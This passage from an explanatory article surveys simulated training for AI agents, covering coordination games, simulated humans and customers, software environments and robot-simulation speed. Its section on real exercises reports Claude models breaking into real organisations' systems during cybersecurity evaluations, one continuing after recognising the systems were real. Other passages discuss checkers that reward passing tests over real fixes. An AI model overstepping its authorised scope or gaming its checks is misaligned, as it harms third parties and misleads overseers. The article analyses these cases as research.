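*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score a point if they choose the same one. An agent that trains with a copy of itself soon scores a perfect 1.0 with that copy, but it averages 0.1 with a stranger. Longer training doesn't help, because its training score is already perfect. Coordination is even less likely when a job depends on several conventions. With ten independent choices between two options, such as who goes first and which side to pass on,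 the agent would match people on all ten in about one in a thousand training runs.

Language is the clearest case. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that agents that invented a language to talk to each other would almost certainly not invent English.

Hu and colleagues' remedy, *other-play*, has the agent practise with a partner that has the same policy but breaks ties differently:

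$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\left[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

Here π¹ and π² are the two players' parts of the policy, J is their expected score, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two identical levers. Suppose one of the ten levers is worth only 0.9 points. Agents trained by ordinary self-play avoid it. Other-play shuffles the partner's labels, so each of the nine better levers yields only 1/9 of a point on average, and the agent learns to choose the 0.9 lever. Two agents trained separately this way will both choose it. Other-play is a form of domain randomization that varies the partner's habits instead of the floor's friction.

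The team tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players can see everybody's cards except their own and have to build up five coloured stacks in order, using a limited supply of hints about colour or number. The maximum score is 25, and three mistakes end the game. These are the average scores:

| Training method | With its training partner | With separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
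| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play, also predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play, also predicting which cards are playable | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The first column does not show the differences that appear in the second. One self-play agent named a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while an agent from another training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

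Hu and colleagues then had 20 members of a board-game club play with two of the agents. The players averaged 15.75 points with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent, and the other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 deals. Both agents had scored much higher with other programs. This self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in the random numbers used in training, so a good score with unfamiliar programs is not much of a guide to a score with people. An earlier bot, hand-written to suit human players, averaged about 15 with them, although in a separate study.

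Other-play also requires someone to specify which features of the game are interchangeable. This is easy for the colours in Hanabi but much harder for the habits of a household.

### Learning from recordings of people

Carroll and colleagues gave their agent a model of a person to practise with. They built a simple version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, plate it and serve it. For each of five kitchens, they recorded about sixteen games between pairs of people and trained a network to imitate the players. The agent then learned to cook alongside that network.

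Agents trained only with themselves or with a population of other agents did very well when paired with agents like themselves. They did far worse with a simulated person that the team had built from recordings held back from training. The agent trained with a different simulated person did much better with this one.

The same pattern appeared with 60 real people, but more weakly. The agent trained with the human model beat both rivals in three kitchens and did about as well as the better one in the other two. Across all five kitchens, its advantage was statistically significant. In some kitchens, it and its human partner outscored two people playing together.

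In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one and stood waiting for soup while its human partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agent would go round in only one direction and kept bumping into people until they gave way.

The result was weaker partly because real people gave way to the agent. They learned its usual route and kept clear of it, which the simulated partner couldn't do. Testing with the simulated partner had therefore made the self-play agents look worse than they were.

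The imitation also played much worse than people in two of the kitchens, the same two where training with it brought no clear benefit. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) later compared such models with recordings of real players, looking at how each pair divided the cooking and the deliveries. It found that the models didn't cover the full range of human behaviour, so tests with them can't fully settle which agent would be the best partner for people.

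Carroll and colleagues doubt that the human model helped merely because its erratic behavior forced the agent to cope with more situations. They reason that training with a varied population of agents should then have had the same effect, and it didn't. They accept that a much wider range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

### Diplomacy with and without human data

In the full game of Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Only one player can win outright, but almost nobody makes progress without allies. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they must show their intentions through their moves. An attack and the order supporting it must match exactly, which leaves room for many incompatible conventions.

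DORA also learned this version without any human data. A player who is as good as the other six should average 14.3% of the points. DORA scored 11.0% among six copies of SearchBot, an older agent that had learned from human games, while SearchBot scored only 1.1% among six DORAs. Each was apparently good at the game as its own copies played it. Two separately trained DORAs also did poorly together, scoring 7.5% and 3.2% when each joined six copies of the other.

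The next agent from the same researchers, Diplodocus, practised by self-play but paid a price for unhuman moves:

$$\tilde u(\pi)=u(\pi)-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$$

The policy τ imitates human players, and D_KL measures how far the agent's policy π departs from it. The smaller λ is, the less the agent plays like a person and the more it plays purely to win. Bakhtin and colleagues varied λ during training to simulate players across this range, and Diplodocus itself then played with a small λ. The penalty resembles Dreamer 4's, but here it is meant to keep the simulated players close to human conventions.

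In a tournament of 200 games, each with one agent and six people, two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26% of the points and ranked first and third of the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, but its lead over DORA is large. DORA's training method had beaten top players one on one, but it produced a roughly average player in games where alliances mattered.

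Cicero, which Meta described in 2022 in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, played the version of the game in which players talk to each other. It combined a language model with planning, inferred the other players' beliefs and intentions from their messages, and wrote messages to suit its plans. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. Cicero, too, relied on human data, which included messages between players on a Diplomacy website, according to the paper's supplement. Even a simulator with perfect rules could not have supplied these messages.

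### Practising with unfamiliar partners

Newer projects try to produce partners varied enough to cover the ways real people behave. One method trains several self-play agents from different random starting points and saves copies throughout training, which gives the learner both clumsy and skilful partners. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes this method and adds a network that generates new partners. The network learns from simulated players, and a small amount of human data then shifts it towards generating partners that behave like people.

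*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) tests agents with 40 people in two of the more complicated *Overcooked* kitchens. In one, the cooks can make either of two dishes from different ingredients, so an agent also has to notice which dish its partner has started.

As with randomized physics, variety of the wrong kind doesn't help. Training with ten thousand partners who all pass on the left doesn't prepare an agent for someone who passes on the right. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues judged that methods without human data had achieved some success in simple settings but hadn't matched people in large cooperative games.

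Language models start with an advantage because they have read about many human conventions, but two models may still have no way to choose between equally good conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tests this with small games, including a miniature Hanabi with two equally good conventions and a safe option that, much like the 0.9 lever, requires no agreement.

### People around robots

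Roboticists accepted long ago that people don't behave optimally. Carroll and colleagues mention work on robots that plan with models of imperfect human behaviour, cars that account for how their movements affect other drivers, and robot movements that people can easily anticipate.

Models of people matter because timing depends on the person as well as the robot. In *Overcooked*, a planning agent designed for a perfectly efficient partner did badly with people, mainly because they were much slower. A robot designed the same way would let go of a cup too early when handing it to someone.

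A model of the human partner helped the planning agent only if the model was exact. When the agent planned with one imitation of a person and then played with another, it sometimes got stuck in a loop and did worse than with no model. A robot would face this problem on top of every error in contact and sensing. A language model could simulate what a person says while taking a cup, but not how her fingers close around the handle.

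### Language models that answer as people

*Generative Agents* (2023), an early and well-known experiment with prompted language models, filled a simulated town called Smallville with characters who had memories and made plans. The researchers interviewed the characters, for example by telling them that their breakfast was burning, and asked 100 people to compare how believable the answers from different versions were. This is a weaker test than predicting what an actual person would do, because a believable character, like one in a novel, may resemble nobody in particular.

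Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tried to predict actual people. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave each interview to a language model, which then answered survey questions as that person. Because people don't always give the same answer twice, the team divided the model's accuracy by the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers two weeks later:

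$$\text{normalized accuracy}=\frac{\text{agreement between model and person}}{\text{agreement between person and own earlier answers}}$$

Normalized accuracy was 85%, compared with about 70% for models given only facts such as age and sex. At 85%, a simulation of someone who repeats 80% of her own answers would match her on about 68% of questions. Accuracy also varied widely between questions. In one analysis using GPT-4o, normalized accuracy was 97% for a question about the respondent's family in childhood but 45% for one about spending on space exploration.

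*Identity from the Outside* (2026) calls this the strongest evidence of its kind, but notes that it covers only recorded answers and short tasks. Nobody in the study talked to a simulated double for an hour or lived with one for a year. A questionnaire also doesn't respond to the person filling it in, so it can't show how people adapt to an agent.

### Simulated customers compared with real ones

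Two studies from 2026 both test this kind of interaction using τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent looks things up and changes orders or bookings in a database. A language model normally plays the customer, and the agent succeeds if the database ends up in the right state.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer on 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%.

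The simulated customers were too easy to deal with. This is how often GPT-4o and people did certain things, as a share of their messages:

| Behaviour | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a short message | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Being polite | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Switching to another approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

A simulated customer tends to give her name, email address, order number and date of purchase all at once, while a real one might say only that she needs to return something. Simulated customers also tend to respond to an agent's mistake by politely trying something else, when a real person may call it ridiculous. An agent trained with simulated customers could learn to wait for details instead of asking for them, and this habit would not hurt its performance until it dealt with real people.

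Better models weren't reliably better at simulating customers. On Zhou and colleagues' overall scale of resemblance to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. When the team told one model how real customers behave, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Four models trained to imitate users or behave like people did no better overall. The agent also succeeded less often with them than with people, apparently because these models couldn't follow the task instructions.

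The models also rated the agent too generously. GPT-5.1 gave it much higher ratings for humanlikeness than the people who had dealt with it did. The automatic database check was a poor substitute for people's opinions, so an agent trained with it as the reward would learn to pass the check rather than to satisfy people. People judged 71% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and a third of those that passed to be partial successes or failures.

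The other study, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues' *Lost in Simulation* (2026), found that changing only the simulator changed an agent's success rate. On the same shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

Seshadri and colleagues then chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, from those on which the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer to those on which it always had. They measured the average error across the levels:

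$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{i=1}^{6}w_i\left|s_i^{\mathrm{human}}-s_i^{\mathrm{sim}}\right|$$

Here s_i is the success rate at level i, and w_i is that level's share of the conversations with people. The average error was 15 points, even though the overall success rates were close, at 50% in simulation (by design) and 45.2% with American participants. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had always failed in simulation, but with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time.

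Some of this is probably chance, because five runs per task are a rough measure of difficulty. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail all five runs about a third of the time. The differences between groups of people, which a test with one typical simulated customer would not have revealed, are harder to attribute to chance. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulation's error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among participants aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%.

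The real people in these studies were also role-playing. None had actually lost a parcel or missed a flight, so genuine customers may be even less patient.

### Where a rough imitation will do

A simulated person only has to be accurate in the ways that matter for the task. A chess program needs no human opponent. A delivery robot that keeps well clear of everyone can probably train with simulated pedestrians who move at roughly human speed and sometimes change direction.

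Surveys are another plausible use because they measure groups, so errors about individuals can cancel out. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that a model small enough to run on a laptop predicted the direction of differences between groups correctly 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographic facts. These questions came from families of surveys that the small model had seen in training. On new questions, it put about 4.7% of respondents under the wrong answer, compared with 3.7% and 3.3% for two versions of Claude. That is accurate enough to help a researcher choose which questions to ask real people, but perhaps not to replace those people when a vote is close.

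Simulated customers are also cheap, fast and available in any number. As with robots, simulated scores that are too high can still put the agents in the right order. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then testing them with real people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check that the ranking holds. Failures in simulation are also informative, since an agent that can't help a customer who volunteers every detail is unlikely to do better with one who types only "wrong size".

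## Training environments for software and office work

The training environment for an agent that works on a computer can run the same code as the booking system or spreadsheet the agent will use at work, so it doesn't need to simulate the physical world. Judging whether the agent did the job well is difficult, and so is supplying the parts of the job that aren't software.

### How an environment is built

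An environment for a language-model agent has five parts:

- The *task* is a written request, such as a complaint that customers can't log in if their password contains an accent.
- The *sandbox* holds a copy of the real software and its data.
- The *tools* are the commands available to the agent, such as reading a file, editing it or running a program.
- The *checker* is a program that inspects the result and calculates the reward.
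- The *reset* returns the sandbox to a saved snapshot before the next attempt.

SWE-bench, a well-known set of programming tasks, takes its tasks and checkers from the history of open-source projects. As Epoch AI explains, the agent receives a project's code as it stood before somebody fixed a bug, and a description of the bug. The checker runs two sets of tests on the agent's version. One set failed before the human fix and passed after it, so it shows whether the agent has fixed the bug. The other set passed both before and after the human fix, so it shows whether the agent has broken features that already worked.

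*SWE-World* (2026) notes that many projects can't become environments this way because they depend on a fragile combination of other programs and won't run reliably in a sandbox. *EnvACE* (2026) describes two alternatives to existing software. A language model can write new programs, databases and checkers, or it can imitate the software and make up its replies. Where no tests exist, *CM2* (2026) rewards the agent according to a checklist.

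### Running the real program

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) divides the gap between simulation and reality into four parts, much as roboticists do: what the agent observes, what actions it can take, how the environment responds, and how the agent is rewarded. For code, the first three can be almost identical in training and in real use. A program that crashes in the sandbox will also crash on a customer's computer if both have the same software and data.

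Formal proof has an even smaller gap between training and reality. Mathematicians can write proofs in the language Lean precisely enough for a program to check every step, and a proof that passes in training is valid everywhere. The remaining risk is that someone states the wrong theorem. If they write "for some number" when they mean "for every number", Lean will accept a proof of the weaker claim.

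The surroundings of most office work are not fixed. A website, for example, may change its layout overnight. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* that websites also rarely offer a reset, and that some actions on them, such as deleting an item, are irreversible. Colleagues and customers are even harder to reproduce, and simulated customers are too polite and forthcoming. The reward can also be wrong, even when every other part of the environment is accurate.

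### What the tests miss

METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, checked SWE-bench's tests against human judgement. Four maintainers of three open-source projects in SWE-bench reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents, most of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI agent had written each change when they decided whether they would accept it.

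The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had adopted, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. On average, the agents scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests. Some of the rejected changes were merely untidy, but some broke other code or didn't fix the fault.

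Each agent had one attempt and couldn't respond to review comments, unlike human programmers, who normally can. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and code quality had been improving from one Claude model to the next. METR doesn't claim that agents are incapable of passing review, but its result shows that an environment can reproduce software perfectly and still judge changes to it by a standard that poorly matches the one people apply.

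Like errors in a simulator, a lenient checker does more harm in training than in testing. Let p be the chance that an attempt really solves the task, and f the chance that a wrong attempt passes anyway. The share of rewarded attempts that are right is:

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}$$

Suppose 5% of wrong attempts pass. If the agent solves the task half the time, 95% of its rewarded attempts are right. If it solves the task once in a hundred attempts, only 17% are. On the hardest tasks, it would learn mainly from wrong answers that happened to pass.

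### Software imitated by language models

Chen and colleagues' system, DreamGym, replaces the software with a language model. It works like this:

1. The team trains a fairly small language model on recorded sessions with the real software. Given the agent's latest action, it reasons about the consequences, then writes a short description of the next page and decides whether the agent has succeeded.
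2. The agent practises with this model instead of the software. Before each reply, the program looks up similar moments in earlier sessions to keep the model closer to the facts.
3. The same model invents new tasks by varying those on which the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, with preference for an even split.
4. The agent learns from its attempts by GRPO or PPO as usual.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on online shopping (WebShop), household tasks described in text (ALFWorld) and a set of realistic websites (WebArena). These are the success rates of one agent, based on the language model Llama 3.1 8B and trained with GRPO:

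| Training | Steps in the actual software | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual software only | 80,000 | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
| DreamGym only | 0 | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
| DreamGym, then actual software | 5,000 | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

The team ran six such comparisons for each set of tasks, using three language models and two training methods. On ALFWorld, agents trained only in DreamGym did worse than those trained in the actual software every time, by two to nine points. On WebArena, they did better every time, but no agent reached 15%, and training in the actual software was a weak baseline because that software has no practical reset. Combining the two kinds of training looks most useful, since on WebShop and ALFWorld it beat training in the actual software alone in nine of twelve comparisons, with a sixteenth as many steps in that software.

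The zero in the table does not count the recorded sessions used to train the imitating model, much as "zero-shot" robots often depend on measurements of the real machine. All three sets of tasks are benchmarks, so even the "actual software" stands in for the live web or a real home.

Later projects report that agents can learn better in simulated software than in the real thing. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), this was true of the Simia-RL system, which trained agents for office tasks, possibly because the simulated replies were more consistent. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, compared practice in an imitated search engine with practice on a live one. The agent's score on a test of gathering information from the web rose from 34.0 to 50.3 with the imitation and to 45.6 with the live engine.

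The team deliberately made the imitation's search results hint at an answer without giving it, so the agent had to open the pages. By the end of the comparison, the agent trained this way was opening about four pages per task, up from 2.5, while the one trained on the live engine had gone down to 1.5. So the imitation, though a poor likeness of the real search engine, did better because its results made answers harder to get. Search was the hardest of seven kinds of software for language models to imitate, with a best score of 38 out of 100 for accuracy and realism, compared with 68 for programming.

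In the team's experiments with other tools, imitation without such instructions did not help. An agent's success rate on tasks across 32 applications fell from 32.4% to 31.5% after training this way. It rose to 36.1% when the imitating model also received instructions on how to respond at each step, including which errors to introduce.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) found a likely reason for this. It gave seven language models the exact state of a program, the code of one of its tools and a command, and asked for the reply and the new state. The models got the state right in 97% to 100% of cases when the command changed nothing, but in only 10% to 23% when it changed something. With five changes at once, no model got more than 4% right.

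The test was strict because the whole state had to match exactly, including some values that were impossible to predict, such as the time on a clock. The models also answered without extended reasoning. Even so, for four of the models, at least half of the wrong states after three or more changes came with a correct reply. An agent might cancel a booking, read that the cancellation had succeeded, and find the booking still there twenty steps later, which could teach it to cancel everything twice.

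These errors matter less in searching and shopping, which mostly involve reading. That may be why imitation has worked well for those tasks. For work that changes records, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes putting a real database behind the simulated tools. The database stores the booking, so the language model no longer has to keep track of it.

### Lee's explanation for uneven progress

AI has advanced much faster in programming and mathematics than in law, sales or architecture. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, argues that simulation explains much of the difference. His argument goes roughly like this:

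1. Developers know how to train a model to a superhuman level on a task if they can replicate the task in a training environment.
2. They can replicate programming, because programming languages have precise rules, and mathematics, because Lean can check proofs.
3. Nearly every other profession involves dealing with people and the wider world, which are almost impossible to simulate.
4. So AI will replace people in those professions much more slowly, and the large disruptions that many expect in 2027 or 2028 won't happen.

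For Lee, programming resembles walking, while most office work resembles hammering a nail. The poor match between simulated and real customers supports him.

However, being able to replicate a task may be enough to train agents for it, but it may not be necessary. Some agents have learned real skills in environments that don't replicate any real task. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) trained agents to answer questions by searching articles about fictional worlds, which a program had generated from templates. The agents got better at real search tasks, and on newer tests they often improved more than agents trained on real-world data. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) found that practice in a plain computer sandbox improved a model's performance on tasks unrelated to code, as well as its answers when it had no computer to use.

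These environments have a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones. For example, a program that generates a fictional family tree can use it to check an answer about who someone's grandmother is. This suggests a rival explanation, that AI advances fastest where a computer can check the result, even if the practice is unrealistic. Code and formal proof are easy both to replicate and to check, so they can't show which property matters more.

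AI research is a better test, because agents can do it with the same programs, processors and articles that people use, but no program can check whether a paper is good. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions from two unpublished papers, one about the personas of language models and the other about detecting when data has changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and further credit for experiments. The original researchers then graded the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

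They rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and their opening ideas resembled those of the original researchers. But they dropped the ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small, weak tests. Other AI programs reviewed the drafts and raised many of the objections that human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

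A second run of one question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, failed in similar ways, although this agent spent its money in just over two days. The evidence is still thin because it covers two questions, the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them were already known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They plan to repeat the experiment with newer models.

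The pattern fits the checking explanation better than a strict version of Lee's. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a program that reliably judged research could drive quick progress through reinforcement learning. The AI reviewers might be a first step toward one, since they usually rejected the drafts. But both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the reviewers would have recognized a good one.

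The length of each attempt is another obstacle. A GRPO group of eight six-day attempts would take 48 days of agent time and up to $24,000 in model use, and might produce only rejections. The attempts could run in parallel, but that would not shorten the experiments within each one.

Lee could reply that the checker is part of the environment, so nobody has replicated a task that lacks a good checker. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* does count reward as part of the gap. But developers still need to know whether the trouble is unrealistic people, which calls for better simulated people, or judging the work, which calls for better judges. Comparing progress in selling and fiction could help them find out. A salesperson's results are easy to count, but her customers are hard to simulate. Fiction presents the opposite problem, because a novelist needs only a word processor but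 nobody can score a novel reliably. Faster progress in selling would therefore suggest that the obstacle is checking, and faster progress in fiction would suggest that it is simulation.

Neither version accounts for the enormous amount of work programmers and mathematicians have put online that models can learn from, or for the many programmers at AI companies who want help with programming. Lee thinks the gap is very small in software, but he notes that the mass unemployment many people expected in the industry hasn't happened. A profession can therefore change more slowly than the models' abilities, perhaps because much of a programmer's job is finding out what people want.

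### When the exercise is real

In a realistic environment, an agent may also reach a live system and mistake it for part of the exercise. Robots in a physics simulator don't face this danger.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases in which this happened. In each exercise, a Claude model had to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. Its instructions said that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the environments had left the machines connected. In six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, models gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had managed to contact two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

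The three models involved came to different conclusions about where they were:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized in all four of its runs that the system was real, and carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be wrong on the real internet. It then talked itself back into believing in the simulation, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026, and never reconsidered.
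- An unreleased research model assumed at first that everything was simulated. It later worked out that its target had no connection with the exercise, concluded that it was real, and stopped.

The most recent model behaved best, but Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases. The company considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, though its account of the false instructions supports the conclusion. The conclusion is least convincing for Opus 4.7, which had recognised that the system was real. Anthropic also says that the lengths Mythos 5 went to were less than ideal, whatever it believed.

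The incidents are also unwelcome evidence that these skills transfer. Anthropic says the models used only basic techniques, but those techniques worked on real organisations without adjustment.

An agent can't settle the question by looking at how realistic its surroundings are, since designers make exercises realistic on purpose. Past experience doesn't help much either. An agent that assumed every target was fictional would have been right in all but about one in 23,500 of the runs that Anthropic reviewed. But the two possible mistakes have very different costs. If p is the probability that the system is real, L the harm from attacking a real one, and c the cost of abandoning an exercise for nothing, the agent should stop when:

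$$pL>(1-p)\,c$$

Abandoning an exercise wastes a little computing time, while breaking into a company can harm thousands of people, so even a small chance that the target is real can be reason enough to stop. Clear limits would make most of this weighing unnecessary. Anthropic thinks the models would probably never have gone onto the internet if their instructions had stated which systems were part of the exercise.

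## How fast simulation runs and what the speed buys

The third step of the argument for a simulated childhood is that a simulator supplies experience faster than the world does. For robots made of rigid parts this is plainly true, and the amount of experience is a simple product:

$$\text{simulated experience}=N\times k\times T$$

N is the number of copies, k is how many times faster than real time each copy runs, and T is the *wall-clock time*, the time that passes in the laboratory. If 4,096 robots run at ten times real time for 15 minutes, each gathers 2.5 hours of experience, and together they gather 4,096 × 10 × 0.25 = 10,240 hours, or about 1.2 simulated years.

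### Where the speed comes from

Most of the speedup comes from N, the number of robots simulated at once. A graphics processor (GPU) contains thousands of small units that do the same calculation on different numbers, which suits a program that moves thousands of identical robots forward by the same fraction of a second. The factor k is the simulated time divided by the time it takes to compute. If the processor needs two milliseconds to work out the next twenty milliseconds of movement, k is ten.

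Engineers also save time by keeping all the data on the graphics processor (GPU). In older setups, the main processor (CPU) calculates the physics and the GPU runs the neural network, so observations and commands must travel between the two at every step. Isaac Gym, which NVIDIA released in 2021, put the physics and the learning on the same GPU. *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for Soccer skills* (2025) reports a speedup of 100 to 1,000 times over CPU-bound simulators. *Isaac Lab* (2025), which describes NVIDIA's successor to Isaac Gym, says Isaac Gym set the standard for later GPU simulators.

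Published speeds are nearly always totals over all copies of the simulation, so they are easy to mistake for the speed of a single copy. NVIDIA's *R²D²*, a company research digest, reports 135,000 frames a second for a walking humanoid. If each frame covers a fiftieth of a second, a common choice for walking robots, the copies together gain 2,700 seconds of experience every second. But if there are 4,096 copies, each runs at about two-thirds of real-time speed.

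Training can be fast even when the physics runs on the CPU. In UniLab, Jia and colleagues had the CPU simulate the next movements while the GPU was still learning from earlier ones. This cut the time needed to teach a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk from 18.3 minutes to 3.0 minutes, because neither processor had to wait for the other. The gain nearly disappears with PPO, which has to finish collecting experience with the current policy before updating it.

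### Measured training times

In 2019, Hwangbo and colleagues needed up to eleven hours to train a policy for the four-legged robot ANYmal. Two years later, Nikita Rudin and colleagues used Isaac Gym to teach ANYmal to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on uneven ground in about twenty.

Humanoids took longer to train, partly because the randomization that makes a policy robust also slows learning. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) cut the training time to 15 minutes on one RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. Their simulated humanoids practised on rough ground with varied friction and body mass, and the program pushed them every few seconds. The policies then worked on real robots of two different models. PPO discards experience after each update, but the algorithms used here store it and learn from it repeatedly, which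 helps when the simulator is the slowest part of the loop.

In *Squint*, Almuzairee and Christensen (2026) did something similar for a small tabletop arm that sees through a camera on its wrist. They trained it on eight tasks, such as lifting a can or stacking one cube on another, for 15 minutes each on an RTX 3090. It learned most of them in under six minutes. The policies succeeded in 96.1% of simulated tests and, with no real-world training, in 73 of 80 trials on the real arm (91.3%). The simulated arm could move faster than was safe for the real one, so the team cut each real movement to 15% of its simulated size and sent commands three times as often. The real arm therefore moved at a little under half the simulated speed.

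In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (Naik, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a four-legged robot learned to walk in about eleven minutes on an RTX 4070 Ti, including three minutes to compile the program. Training used 8,192 simulated copies of the robot, which took 250 million steps between them. At fifty steps a second, that is 58 days of experience, or about ten minutes per copy. Training took eight minutes without the compiling, so each copy ran only slightly faster than real time.

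### The dispute over Genesis

Training times for a working policy are harder to inflate than raw simulation speeds. In December 2024, a large group of university and industry researchers released Genesis, a free simulator that they said could run 430,000 times faster than reality. OODA Loop's *New physics sim trains robots 430,000 times faster than reality* repeated a claim by Jim Fan, an NVIDIA researcher who had contributed to the project, that an hour of computing gives a robot ten years of training experience, though at 430,000 times real time it would give 49 years. *Why A New Physics Simulator*, a page of the Genesis documentation, claimed speeds 10 to 80 times those of other GPU simulators without any loss of accuracy.

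Stone Tao, a developer of the rival simulator ManiSkill, ran his own tests and argued on his blog that Genesis was about 150 times slower than claimed. In its reply, the Genesis team confirmed that the figure in its announcement came from a robot arm in a static setting. A simulator has very little to calculate for an arm that holds still and touches nothing, but an arm in training moves constantly and often hits things, and calculating those contacts takes up much of the computation. The reply also included a long series of benchmarks, with added tests in which the arm moved at random, collided with objects and grasped them.

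If Tao's factor is right, Genesis ran at about 2,900 times real time, summed over all copies. This is close to the 2,700 that NVIDIA's figure implies for its humanoid, though the two tests used different robots. At that speed, a robot would get about four months of experience per hour rather than ten years.

### What more attempts can fix

Even an accurate speed figure says little about how well the robot will work in reality. A rough way to see why is to split the policy's real-world error into two parts:

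$$E_{\mathrm{real}}(n)\approx E_{\mathrm{sim}}+\frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here n is the amount of simulated experience. The second term is what the policy has yet to learn from the simulator, and it shrinks as n grows. The square root is typical of averaging over random samples, but real learning curves vary. E_sim is the error that would remain after the policy had learned everything it could from the simulator. Faster simulation increases n but does not change E_sim. Similarly, the simulation lemma bounds the performance gap by the simulator's errors and has no term for the number of attempts.

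Suppose a robot arm trained in simulation drops 10% of real cups because the simulated cups were slightly less slippery. After one simulated year, it drops another 20% because it hasn't finished learning, for a total of 30%. A hundred times more experience reduces the second part to 2% and the total to 12%. Another hundredfold increase reduces the total to 10.2%. Both speed-ups are equally impressive as engineering, but the second prevents few additional drops.

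Neither part is this simple in practice. More training can increase the error from the simulator, because it gives the policy more chances to find flaws to exploit, as the agents that slid along walls in Habitat did. But Truong and colleagues got better policies from a crude simulator, perhaps because it supplied experience much faster. Giving up some accuracy for speed makes sense while the policy still has a lot to learn, but not once most of its remaining failures come from the simulator.

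### What slows the loop down

More accurate simulations run slower, partly because they use shorter time steps. Calculating contacts 240 times per simulated second takes about four times as much work as calculating them 60 times.

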